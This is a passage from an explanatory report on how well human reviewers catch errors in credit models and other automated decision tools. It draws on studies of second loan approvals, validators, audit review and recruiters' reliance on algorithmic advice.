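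Only one bank used both regimes on a large scale, with 2,192 ratings that needed approval and 757 that did not. The gap there was 0.09 notches and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.16 notches and became significant when the researchers stopped controlling for the loan officer's experience and gender. Brown and colleagues take the larger figure as confirmation of their main result, because the need for approval at this bank was correlated with the officer's experience. But that correlation also means the larger figure may partly reflect differences in experience. The 0.09 estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.25, so it is compatible both with no inflation and with the full 0.2 notches.

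If the inflation is real, loan officers are acting strategically rather than through inattention. Officers who left the work to the credit officer would tick "average" more often and make fewer overrides, but Brown and colleagues found no significant sign of either across the six banks. Loan officers gave about as many opinions as when they had the final say, but favoured the client more.

One explanation from economic theory is that loan officers exaggerate because credit officers expect them to and mark proposals down. An honest loan officer's client would end up with too low a rating, so all loan officers exaggerate a little, even though the credit officer is not fooled on average. This bargaining can distort a rating even when nobody has overlooked a mistake in the model.

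### What the credit officers corrected

Credit officers left most proposals unchanged. For each notch a loan officer had added, they took off 0.12 on average, equivalent to reversing about one in eight ratings inflated by one notch. The equivalent figure for overrides was about one in six. They took off almost nothing when the extra notch came from favourable answers to the seven questions.

A credit officer can easily spot an override and can challenge the written reason that comes with it, but would find it much harder to dispute a colleague's opinion that a firm's management is above average.

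Experienced loan officers seem to have adapted to this. The table splits the effect of required approval at the median of 22 completed ratings.

| Effect of required approval, in notches | Less experienced loan officers | More experienced loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Through the seven answers | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Through overrides | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Experienced and less experienced loan officers inflated ratings by about the same amount, but the experienced ones relied more on the method that credit officers rarely corrected. Credit officers were no stricter with loan officers who habitually proposed high ratings. Loan officers also did not propose a lower rating the next time after being corrected.

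Some of the upgrades were deserved, so the figure of one in eight is not a catch rate. Brown and colleagues had default records from two of the banks, covering 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults. When loan officers had the final say, clients they upgraded by one notch were 1.4 percentage points less likely to default than clients with similar quantitative scores. When a credit officer had to approve the rating, the difference was 1.3 points. Among financially weak firms, the differences were 4.0 and 5.5 points, respectively.

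Loan officers therefore knew something useful about their clients, and their opinions predicted default about as well whether or not a second person would review them. This counts against the idea that the first reviewer stops making an effort. It also suggests that loan officers took some care in choosing which clients to favour.

The credit officers' corrections, by contrast, had no detectable relation to later defaults. The estimate is fairly precise, but a one-notch correction could still predict a change in default risk of up to about 0.7 percentage points, roughly half of what a loan officer's upgrade predicted. Brown and colleagues conclude that the second approval did not make the ratings more informative, and they doubt the value of the four-eyes principle for managing risk.

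This test may understate the credit officers' skill. A lower rating can lead the bank to lend less or demand more collateral, which could prevent the default that would have shown the correction was right. Defaults were also less common among ratings that needed approval, at 3.7% compared with 5.6%. The difference may be due to the larger firms or the mix of the two banks, and the researchers do not attribute it to the second approval. But a second approver could reduce a bank's losses even if individual corrections did little to predict which clients would default. Testing this would require comparing similar loans with and without a second approval.

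### Mortgages on either side of a cut-off

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) made this comparison with about 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank. According to the working-paper version (Berg, 2014), the loan officer enters the applicant's data, and the system calculates a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value.

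The system then assigns each application a colour. The loan officer can approve a green application alone. A credit officer in the risk department must approve a yellow one. The bank refuses red applications, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. Unlike in the German traffic-light system, yellow here marks the riskier applications, and the credit officer reviews a loan that the loan officer wants to make.

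Within two years, 3.2% of yellow loans and 2.8% of green loans had defaulted. These rates are weak evidence of the second approval's effect, because yellow loans were riskier to begin with. Berg therefore studied a change in the bank's rules. Until April 2009, only loans for more than the home's value needed a second approval. From May 2009, the bank also required one for some smaller loans to applicants with poor ratings. For loans of 90% to 100% of the home's value, the new rule applied to ratings 6 to 8.

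| Rating (loans of 90–100% of the home's value) | Second approval | Defaults on loans requested before May 2009 | Defaults on loans requested from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never required | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| 6 | Required from May 2009 | 14.2% | 2.5% |
| 7 | Required from May 2009 | 17.4% | 3.5% |
| 8 | Required from May 2009 | 16.0% | 4.8% |

Defaults fell in every row, presumably in part because the economy improved, but they fell much further where the bank had introduced a second approval. Across all the loans affected by the change, Berg estimates that the odds of default fell by about 60% more than could be explained by the general decline. Before the change, default rates for affected and unaffected loans followed similar trends. The extra fall also came abruptly around May 2009, which makes a gradual economic cause less likely.

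The second method, regression discontinuity, compares loans on either side of the cut-off after the change. Applicants rated 6 are somewhat riskier than those rated 5 and defaulted more often before May 2009, but less often afterwards. After allowing for the usual rise in defaults as ratings worsen, Berg estimates that the second approval cut the odds of default by about 66%, or roughly three percentage points.

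This method works best when applicants on either side of the cut-off are nearly identical. But ratings come only in whole notches, so even the closest applicants across the cut-off differ by a full notch. The main estimate uses only 4,013 loans, with ratings from 4 to 7. The method would also fail if the bank treated loans differently at the cut-off in another way, such as by charging a higher interest rate. Berg checked with the bank's staff that it did not.

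Loan officers could also have distorted the comparison by adjusting an applicant's data until a rating of 6 became a 5. Dubious loans would then have moved into the group that needed no second approval, making the other group look better. The bank had stored the first data entered for each application, so Berg could correct for this by using the original rating. The estimated reduction shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but it became less certain and was significant only at the 10% level.

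### Were the refusals right?

The credit officers accepted about 80% of the applications that needed their approval. Yellow applications led to a loan 28% of the time, compared with 43% for green ones. Both figures are low partly because many applicants accepted an offer from another bank.

Nobody knows how the refused applicants would have performed, but Berg makes a rough estimate. Suppose that 5% of loans would have defaulted without a second approval, and that only 2.5% of the approved loans did. The refused applications must account for the difference, so if credit officers refused one in five, 15% of the refused loans would have defaulted. The working paper gives the 15% figure, but its calculation starts from a one-third reduction in the number of loans, which implies 10%.

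Of 100 applications, five would end in default if granted. Under the one-in-five assumption, the credit officer refuses 20 of the 100, including three that would have defaulted and 17 that would have been repaid. If the loan officer would otherwise have granted all 100, the catch rate is 60% and the false override rate is 18%. These rates are calculated from assumptions, not measured, but they illustrate what halving defaults could involve.

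Refusing 17 good borrowers to avoid three defaults is profitable only if a default costs the bank more than about six times what it earns on a good loan. If credit officers refused one in three, the figure would be nine times. The bank expected to lose about 31% of a yellow loan after a default, and its average margin was about 1% a year. Over the two years in which Berg counted defaults, one default would have cost about 15 times the earnings on a good loan. The real ratio is lower because a good mortgage keeps earning money after two years, but it is reasonable to think the refusals were profitable.

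### The devil's advocate

Berg attributes the result to the two officers' opposing interests. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, so they had a reason to stress the arguments for a loan. Credit officers received a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them if too many loans defaulted, so they looked for arguments against a loan. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications kept them from refusing too many.

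The comparison is with the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who argued against candidates for sainthood. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg described the devil's advocate as someone who "doesn't know more" but has different incentives. Such an advocate rarely defeats a candidate, because expecting opposition is enough to make the other side behave. If credit officers work the same way, part of their effect is that loan officers improve weak applications or never press them, and a count of refusals would miss this.

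The credit officers worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They saw electronic copies of the documents, such as proof of income and the home valuation, and could question the loan officer by phone or email. Each handled particular branches and so learned over time which loan officers to trust.

A few cases from the bank show what credit officers noticed. One couple, both aged 45, had no savings and two expensive car loans, and wanted to buy an old house that needed renovation. Nobody had allowed for the renovation costs, and the credit officer refused the loan. Another applicant owned a flat, and its rent appeared twice in the data, both times including the tenant's heating and utility payments. The credit officer found the mistake, and the corrected income was too low for the loan.

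In the doubled-rent case, a second reviewer clearly caught a wrong model output. Closer review also helped a young couple with fixed-term jobs and no savings, who got their mortgage after the credit officer asked for their CVs and saw excellent degrees and internships at well-known firms. But these cases are selected illustrations, and Berg does not report how often credit officers found errors in the data.

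The evidence for the devil's advocate explanation is indirect. If the second approval worked because credit officers had more expertise, it should have made the most difference to the loans of less experienced loan officers. If it worked because loan officers were reluctant to refuse familiar customers, it should have mattered most for those customers. Berg found neither pattern and concluded that incentives were the likely cause. His estimates for these subgroups were imprecise, however. Every credit officer at the bank also had the same kind of incentives, so the study can't show whether a second person with no reason to oppose the loan would have done as well. Experiments with loan officers' pay are a more direct test of the role of incentives.

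### Data that change until the score passes

A second reviewer can also receive a file that someone has already adjusted to satisfy the model. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank that based its lending decisions only on recorded data. Loan officers could not override the system's refusals, but they could change the data and request a new rating as often as they liked. They requested 442,255 ratings in total.

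In one application from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and the loan officer entered existing debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The resulting rating was 12, one notch too poor for a loan. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and granted the loan.

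Loan officers earned a fee for each completed loan, and their bonuses could reach 25% of their fixed salary. The bonuses did not depend on whether customers repaid. In January 2009, the bank tightened its rating cutoff from 14 to 11 (lower is better) but left officers' targets unchanged. Applications first rated 12 had previously passed but now failed, and the average number of ratings that officers requested for them promptly rose by 0.83.

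Some repeated entries were presumably honest corrections, but near the cut-off, loans with many entries defaulted more often than others with the same final rating, which suggests that not all were. Among loans that only just passed after January 2009, 10.1% of those with more than two entries defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of the rest. Before the change, at the old cut-off, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference for loans with better ratings, where loan officers had no need to manipulate the entries. Defaults were also higher when officers made their changes quickly, and when they had lowered the customer's recorded debts or expenses. These are easier to falsify than income, because the officer only has to leave something out.

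Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report in the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

The bank's official systems kept only the last set of data. A reviewer who opened the file of the customer with €23,000 of debts would have seen debts of €10,000 and a rating that was correct for that figure, so recalculating the score would not have revealed anything. The reviewer would have needed independent evidence of the debts, or the earlier entries, which survived only in a risk-management system that the bank rarely used. The bank later checked the documents for a random sample of loans, but nobody checked each loan before the bank granted it.

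### Why a second approval helped in one study and not in the other

Loan officers' and credit officers' interests conflicted in much the same way at the Swiss banks and the mortgage lender, so conflicting incentives alone cannot explain the different results. Incentives explain why loan officers try to improve a rating or an application. How well a credit officer can counter this depends on the evidence and the decision to be made.

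| | Ratings of small Swiss firms | European mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the second approval | Loan officer's rank and the bank's exposure to the client | Poor rating or high loan-to-value ratio |
| What the loan officer contributes | Facts, seven opinions and a possible override | Mainly facts about the applicant and the home |
| What the credit officer decides | The final rating | Whether to grant the loan |
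| What the researchers compared | Corrections with later defaults | Default rates with and without a second approval |

Someone in another city can verify many of the claims in a mortgage file, using a payslip to confirm income and a valuation to check the condition of the house. A small firm's prospects depend more on the quality of its managers and the outlook for its business, which the loan officer is better placed to judge. Brown and colleagues give this as a reason why their results differ from Berg's. It also fits the behaviour of the Swiss credit officers, who challenged visible overrides but not the seven opinions.

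The rule that triggers a review also affects whether loan officers can avoid it. At the Swiss bank, review depended on rank and exposure, so a loan officer could only try to influence the result. At the mortgage lender, a better rating could remove the need for a second approval. This rule concentrated credit officers' time on risky loans, but it gave loan officers a reason to manipulate the data on loans just below the cut-off.

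The two studies also measured different outcomes, so both results could be true of the same bank. The Swiss study shows that individual corrections added little information, but it does not estimate how approval affected losses. Credit officers may be poor at deciding whether a firm deserves a 5 or a 6 and still prevent losses by stopping the worst loans. The mortgage study has a good estimate of the effect on defaults but does not identify which refusals were right. Defaults could have halved even if the lender's credit officers refused 17 good borrowers for every three bad ones.

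Neither study can measure what share of model errors the loan officer, the credit officer or the two together caught, because the researchers did not start with a set of model outputs they knew to be wrong. The Swiss records show that loan officers kept giving opinions when someone else would review them, but not how carefully they had checked the accounts. The mortgage records do not show whether the loan officer who entered the rent twice would have noticed the mistake if a credit officer had not been due to read the file.

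## Whether second-line reviewers find faults in the model itself

A credit officer who reads one file at a time can notice that rent appears twice, but cannot see that a model gives too much weight to time in the current job or treats missing debt data as zero. Second-line validators are responsible for finding such faults.

In principle, researchers can measure a validator's catch rate as they would a loan officer's, by starting with known faults and counting how many the validator finds. Experiments with auditors and spreadsheet checkers test work similar to parts of a validator's job. Enforcement records show in more detail how a fault at one bank persisted for years.

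### What a validator checks

A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that a car loan will default within a year. A validator usually begins with the concept, asking whether the model measures what the bank needs to know. A one-year estimate may be a poor guide to a loan that runs for six years. If the developers trained the model only on applicants whom loan officers had approved, it may also work badly on the kinds of applicants the officers used to refuse.

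The validator then checks the data by tracing a sample of records back to their source and looking for impossible values. Someone doing this in Allegheny County could have discovered why some child-welfare scores were wrong, which the hotline staff apparently never did.

A validator can check the code by rebuilding the calculation from the documentation and running the same applicants through both versions. If the results differ, at least one version contains an error. Matching results are less informative, because if the documentation is wrong, both versions will be wrong too.

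Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a weak test of a model when there are few loans. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default within a year, when the true rate is 3%. Among 500 borrowers, the bank should then expect 15 defaults instead of the predicted 10. A validator who accepts no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm would have to see at least 16 defaults before declaring the model wrong, which would happen only a little over 40% of the time. With 5,000 borrowers, the same test would detect the error more than 99% of the time.

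These figures assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so a validator can't easily tell a faulty model from a bad year. The test also misses any fault that makes the bank refuse reliable applicants, because the bank has no repayment record for them.

Validators also question the developers about their choices, such as why they left out a variable or which alternatives they tried. American bank supervisors call this "effective challenge".

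When a validator finds a fault, the model becomes safer only if someone also recognises how serious the fault is and someone repairs it properly. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the bank removes only 51% of its faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An experiment that stops when the reviewer reports an error measures only the first step.

### Reading through formulas

Spreadsheet experiments imitate the part of validation in which someone reads a model's formulas. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 undergraduates in management information systems a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. Panko notes that this agrees with earlier studies of spreadsheets and computer programs.

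In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues describe the earlier research less favourably, writing that reviewers find few of the errors in a spreadsheet even when explicitly looking for them. In their own experiment, 113 MBA students also searched for eight planted errors, on a single page.

A catch rate of 63% is higher than the 39% among people who judged used-car prices, but a validator may need a much higher rate because a single faulty formula can affect every applicant. Suppose a model has 100 formulas and the developer has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, which is within the range that laboratory studies of spreadsheet building have found. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one formula is still wrong falls as more people check the model.

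| Checks by reviewers who each find 63% of the errors | Average number of errors left | Chance that at least one error is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 87% |
| One | 0.74 | 52% |
| Two, independent of each other | 0.27 | 24% |

One check removes most of the errors but leaves a fault in about half of such models. A second check would help considerably, although two validators are unlikely to be fully independent, since they read the same documentation and probably find the same errors hard to spot.

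The students' 63% is hard to compare with a bank validator's catch rate. A validator has more training and may have weeks rather than an hour or two. But a credit model can be far larger than a classroom spreadsheet, and a validator does not know whether it contains eight errors or none. Reading formulas also does not reveal that a developer chose the wrong definition of default and then programmed it correctly.

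### Simple and complex errors in audit files

Audit firms review work in layers, much as banks do. A senior auditor checks the working papers, which document the tests and their results, and then a more experienced manager reviews them. In *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) tested how well these teams find two kinds of error, mechanical and conceptual. In a credit model, a column of incomes shifted down one row would be a mechanical error, and training only on approved applicants would be a conceptual one.

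Seniors found more of the mechanical errors and managers found more of the conceptual ones, whereas in many of the laboratory experiments on social loafing both partners did the same job with the same skills. The seniors' and managers' results suggest that a bank gains more from a second validator with different expertise than from one with the same background as the first.

Owhoso and colleagues also compared real review teams of a senior and a manager with "nominal" teams, in which a senior and a manager worked individually and the researchers pooled their findings. The real teams found fewer mechanical errors than the nominal teams but about as many conceptual ones.

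Social loafing would explain this if managers assumed that seniors had already dealt with the simple errors, or seniors assumed that managers would. But a manager might also miss a mistake by trusting a senior's clean working papers too much. Whatever the cause, the loss did not extend to conceptual faults, so a bank that counted only those would not have noticed it.

These results all apply to auditors working in the industry they specialised in. Auditors working outside it were not effective at finding errors, and real teams did worse than nominal ones on both kinds of error. If the same is true of validators, a bank cannot assume that someone good at examining mortgage models will be good at examining farm-lending models.

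If seniors are better at finding mechanical errors and managers at finding conceptual ones, they can complement one another without dividing up the work in advance. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, 35 managers and 39 seniors reviewed a realistic set of working papers, half of them concentrating on one kind of error and half looking for everything. The Journal of Accountancy reports that those who concentrated on one kind needed more time on average and made more errors, and it advises firms to have both levels review everything.

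#### What supervisors believe about their reviewers

In *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008) asked audit partners to predict which planted errors managers and seniors would find in working papers, and compared the predictions with what managers and seniors had found. The partners considerably overestimated their subordinates' ability to find the errors.

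Their predictions were more accurate for managers than for seniors, and for mechanical errors than for conceptual ones, but no more accurate for important errors than for unimportant ones. This matters for layered review because people decide how carefully to check partly based on what they think others have caught. Suppose a model contains ten faults and the head of risk believes that the validators find eight. If they find only five, five remain rather than the expected two, and the head of risk may approve a wider use of the model than is safe.

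*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that audit reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about errors in working papers, and that seniors were no better than less experienced staff auditors in this respect. Asking validators how sure they are that a model is sound would therefore give a bank a poor estimate of how many faults they have missed. The bank would learn more by planting faults in a model and counting how many the validators find.

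### Auditors who weigh a machine's second opinion

A validator sometimes tests a bank's model against a second model. When the two disagree, the result depends on how much the validator trusts the second model. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, studied a similar problem in auditing. Their working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details of the experiment.

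The participants were 170 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. Each led the audit of a fictional bank, Heartland National. The disputed figure was the bank's allowance for loan losses, the money it sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. The allowance depends partly on how much the bank could recover by selling the property securing each loan, and many of the valuations were out of date because property prices had risen.

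The audit firm updated the valuations with three price indices. Heartland used only the two that gave the highest values, so its allowance was lower. If the audit firm's figures were right, Heartland's profit would be $28 million too high. Heartland's managers were confident in their method and did not want to change the allowance. The participants had to recommend how large an adjustment to propose.

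The researchers told some participants that the audit firm's figures came from its in-house human specialists, and others that they came from its own AI system. Both groups saw the same figures and the same description of their reliability. The researchers also varied how Heartland's own valuations were produced. The valuations came either from a uniform procedure that applied detailed market data to every loan, or from loan officers and credit analysts who used their judgement and a variety of methods. Heartland's values were the same in both cases.

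| Source of the audit firm's figures | Average adjustment when Heartland used a uniform procedure | Average adjustment when Heartland used staff judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.8 million | $22.1 million |
| AI system | $11.2 million | $19.9 million |

In three of the four groups, participants proposed to correct between 71% and 79% of the $28 million. In the fourth, where an AI system contradicted a uniform procedure, they proposed to correct only 40%.

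Participants rated the quality of Heartland's evidence higher when it came from the uniform procedure, whether people or the AI system had contradicted it. But the higher rating led to clearly smaller adjustments only among participants whose contradicting figures came from the AI system. Both groups agreed about equally strongly that their firm considered the source of those figures credible, so the difference was not simply due to a belief that the AI system lacked the firm's approval.

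The uniform procedure was no safer from bias than staff judgement. The working paper points out that replacing a single price index changes the estimated value of every property, which would be a typical fault in a credit model. The participants still gave the procedure credit for being systematic. A validator could make the same mistake with a model that consistently applies a bad but well-documented assumption.

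Algorithm aversion usually leads people to override a model too often. Here it had the opposite effect, because the AI system was used to check the client's estimate. Participants who discounted the system's figures adjusted that estimate less. A bank that uses one model to look for faults in another could have the same problem if its validators trust the developers more than the checking model.

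The evidence for part of this result is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who could not correctly recall where the audit firm's figures came from or how Heartland had made its estimate. With all 199 people included, the effect of the AI system no longer differed significantly with the client's procedure (p = 0.16, one-sided). Excluding people for failing to recall these details can also make the remaining groups less comparable, since some versions of the case may have been harder to follow.

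The experiment also does not provide a catch rate, because there was no correct allowance, only signs that the client's was biased. An auditor who proposed $11 million had therefore not objectively missed anything. Only 4% of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, and auditors with more experience of AI might react differently. The way the system is described might also matter. In a later study by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, summarised by Gies College of Business (2025), reliance depended partly on how a firm described its AI's ability to adapt.

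### A fee formula at Wells Fargo

In an experiment, an auditor's task ends when they report a disagreement. At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, staff noticed a fault in a lending tool, but it continued to harm borrowers for more than four years.

The bank used the tool to decide which struggling mortgage borrowers to offer a loan modification, a change in the terms that makes the loan easier to repay. Errors in the tool's formulas overstated the attorneys' fees for a foreclosure, so the bank sometimes failed to offer a modification to borrowers who qualified. This is a different task from predicting whether a new applicant will default, but a credit model can have the same kind of fault.

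The history comes from *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement between the bank and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator of consumer lending. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to those findings, the error had begun by 2011. In late 2013, the bank became aware of it, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' ability to obtain a loan modification. The bank tried to correct the formula anyway. In March 2018, it determined that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some borrowers. The error lasted until April 2018.

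The bank first disclosed the problem publicly in August 2018. It said that the affected customers had been in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015, and that it had corrected the error that October, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo says error cost more people their homes than first thought*. This is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's finding that the bank had known since March that the fault remained. In November, after a wider review, the bank extended the period to 30 April 2018, when it had introduced new controls (Fortune, 2018).

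The number of people affected rose with each account.

| Date of the account | Borrowers affected | Foreclosures among them |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018 | 870 | About 545 |
| December 2022 | About 3,200 mortgage accounts | Some, but no separate figure |

The last row may cover a broader group because it includes every account where the error led to an incorrect outcome, not just refusals. The bank initially set aside $8 million for compensation, according to a law firm's page, *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*. By the time of the CFPB settlement, the figure had risen to about $77.2 million, or roughly $24,000 per account.

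According to a company filing quoted on the same law firm's page, an "internal review" identified the error. In the narrow sense, then, the bank's own checking did catch the fault. But in 2013 the bank wrongly judged that nobody had been harmed, and its later repair failed. A study that planted this error and asked reviewers to report it would have counted the bank's review as a success.

The settlement does not make clear whether the second line or the department that ran the tool carried out the 2013 review. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, criticised the second line directly when it examined the bank's whole programme for borrowers in difficulty. Its *Consent Order* (2021) attributes the bank's failure to detect wrong modification decisions in time to inadequate controls, insufficient independent oversight and ineffective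 governance. It adds that internal audit, which checks the other departments, had not covered all aspects of problems that the bank had already identified. Again, the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order does not mention the fee formula.

The remedies in the order show which checks the OCC wanted. They include:

- analysing what could go wrong before staff change a tool
- testing after the change that it does what they intended
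- independently testing whether the decisions are accurate
- tracing customer complaints back to their causes
- having someone independent oversee the people who decide whether a known error has harmed borrowers

The second and last of these closely match what went wrong with the fee formula. A simple test after the attempted repair would have been to calculate the fees for some recent cases by hand and compare them with the tool's figures. Someone could also have rerun old refusals with the correct fees to see whether any decision changed. Either test could have exposed the problem without waiting for borrowers to default or recover.

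Comparing predicted and actual repayment would have been far less useful, because when the bank wrongly refused a modification and foreclosed, it never learned whether the borrower would have kept up the reduced payments. Someone looking only at the foreclosures might even have concluded that the tool had correctly identified borrowers who could not keep their homes.

The CFPB settlement also describes a fault that any employee who spoke to the customer could have spotted. From July 2013 to September 2018, the bank wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and therefore never considered them for a type of modification that requires no application. An inflated legal fee is harder to spot because it looks plausible in a single file, yet both faults lasted for years. Correcting one customer's record would not necessarily have led anyone to look for the others.

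The OCC imposed a $250 million penalty with its order (OCC 2021). It ended the order in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order* (2025), nearly seven years after the bank stopped the error.

### Why published failures give no failure rate

A bank has little reason to announce that a validator found a faulty formula before anyone used it. The Wells Fargo case became public because the fault persisted, harmed many customers and led to compensation. Published cases therefore mostly involve faults that reviewers missed or handled badly, and counting them cannot show how good reviewers are.

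The number of model faults that become public is not enough to work out what share validators catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers make 1,000 serious faults in a decade, validators catch 90% of them, and one in ten of the remaining 100 becomes public. The public would see ten faults. It would also see ten if developers made only 200, validators caught half, and the same share of the remaining 100 became public.

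The cases that become public are also not typical of the faults that survive. Customers complain, and regulators order compensation, when a bank charges too much or takes someone's home. A fault that gives customers an undeserved advantage may show up only as slightly higher losses, which the bank may attribute to the economy. An applicant whom a faulty model refuses may borrow from a competitor and never learn why they were refused. Faults at large banks probably also receive more attention.

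Another part of the CFPB settlement describes an automated system that flagged deposit accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit and passed them to employees for review. Between 2011 and October 2016, the bank usually responded to suspected fraud by freezing all of the customer's accounts, which affected more than a million customers. The CFPB later called the automated filter faulty. But the settlement does not give the number of accounts that employees cleared, so it cannot be used to calculate how often they corrected the system. For the fee formula, it gives the number of accounts with wrong outcomes but not the total number of cases the tool assessed.

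Individual cases can still show how review fails. Wells Fargo noticed a fault, misjudged its effects and believed it had fixed the problem. One case does not establish that such failures are common, or that more reviewers would have prevented this one.

A bank could estimate the catch rate on its own models by having two validators examine the same model without talking to each other. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The first validator found eight of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of about 80%, and the second found eight of the first's 12, or about 67%. The estimated total is 15 faults (12 × 10 / 8), and together they found 14. The method assumes that all faults are equally hard to find and that the validators work independently. If some faults are hard for both validators to find, they will appear on neither list, and the estimated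 catch rates will be too high. Planting a few hard-to-find faults would help correct for this.

Random assignment could show whether a second validator is worth the cost. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* describes a study that used this method with professional software developers. For 88 inspections, the researchers drew reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers and randomly varied whether one, two or four people inspected the code. They also varied whether a second team inspected it afterwards and, if so, whether the developers first had to fix the defects the first team had found. They recorded the effort, the time taken and the rate at which reviewers detected defects.

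A bank could assign validators to model changes in the same way. If it also told only a random half of the first validators that a colleague would check the model after them, it could measure directly whether knowing this made them less careful.

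## Why a reviewer's attention falls

Social loafing may explain why people check less carefully when a colleague is also checking, but reviewers who work alone miss errors too. The people who judged used-car prices by themselves accepted 61% of the wrong advice. Reviewers may miss errors partly because checking brings them little benefit, particularly when the system is usually right.

### Less to gain from checking a better system

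In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this idea mathematically, using the example of a recruiter who screens job candidates with a system's help. The same reasoning applies to a loan officer assessing a borrower.

1. A candidate is either good or bad, and a share *p* of candidates are good.
2. The system gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have the probability density *a* × *s*ᵃ⁻¹, and bad candidates' scores have the density *a* × (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹. The number *a* is the system's precision. At *a* = 1, good and bad candidates get the same spread of scores, so the score is useless. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' scores towards 0.
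3. From the score, the recruiter works out the chance that the candidate is good, which by Bayes' rule is *s*ᵃ⁻¹*p* / [*s*ᵃ⁻¹*p* + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)].
4. The recruiter can act on that chance or investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth but costs *C*, measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to the recruiter. It is worthwhile only if the chance lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.
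5. A more precise system pushes the chance towards 0 or 1 for most candidates, so the recruiter investigates fewer of them.

The table works this out for a case in which half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | System's errors per 1,000 | Errors left after review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 500 | 0 | 100% |
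| 75% | 80% | 250 | 10 | 96% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 125 | 16 | 88% |
| 97% | 10% | 31 | 7 | 79% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3 | 73% |

When the system's accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%, the final decisions get worse because the recruiter's checking declines faster than the system's error rate. With further improvement, the number of errors in the final decisions falls again, even though the recruiter catches a shrinking share of the system's mistakes. A low catch rate can therefore coincide with very few final errors.

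The recruiter in this example is not being careless. Moving from the 75% system to the 87.5% one saves 394 investigations per 1,000 candidates and adds only six errors. The recruiter values the saved effort as much as about 39 correct decisions. The arrangement is bad for the employer only if an error harms the employer much more than it harms the recruiter.

Dell'Acqua assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth, which is unrealistic for lending. The American loan specialists who judged Home Credit applications were right less often than the model. He acknowledges that real reviewers are imperfect and argues that accuracy would still fall before it rose. But if reviewers are much less accurate than the model, less checking could improve the decisions. His result that algorithm aversion never makes decisions worse follows from the same assumption and does not fit the experiments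 with old loans.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He had built the résumés from an OECD survey that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were correct. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

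Some recruiters had no system. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their system was. The recruiters practised on 12 résumés with feedback, and the results come from the remaining 32, which they assessed without feedback. In the table, each figure for recruiters with a system is the average for the group without one plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of the difference.

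| Accuracy of the system alone | Recruiters' correct decisions | Accuracy score (1–10) | Recommendations followed | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 72.3% | 7.08 | – | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% system did slightly better than those with the 85% system, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The difference in the ten-point score, which also reflects how confident recruiters were in each decision, is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06). The difference in the share of correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5).

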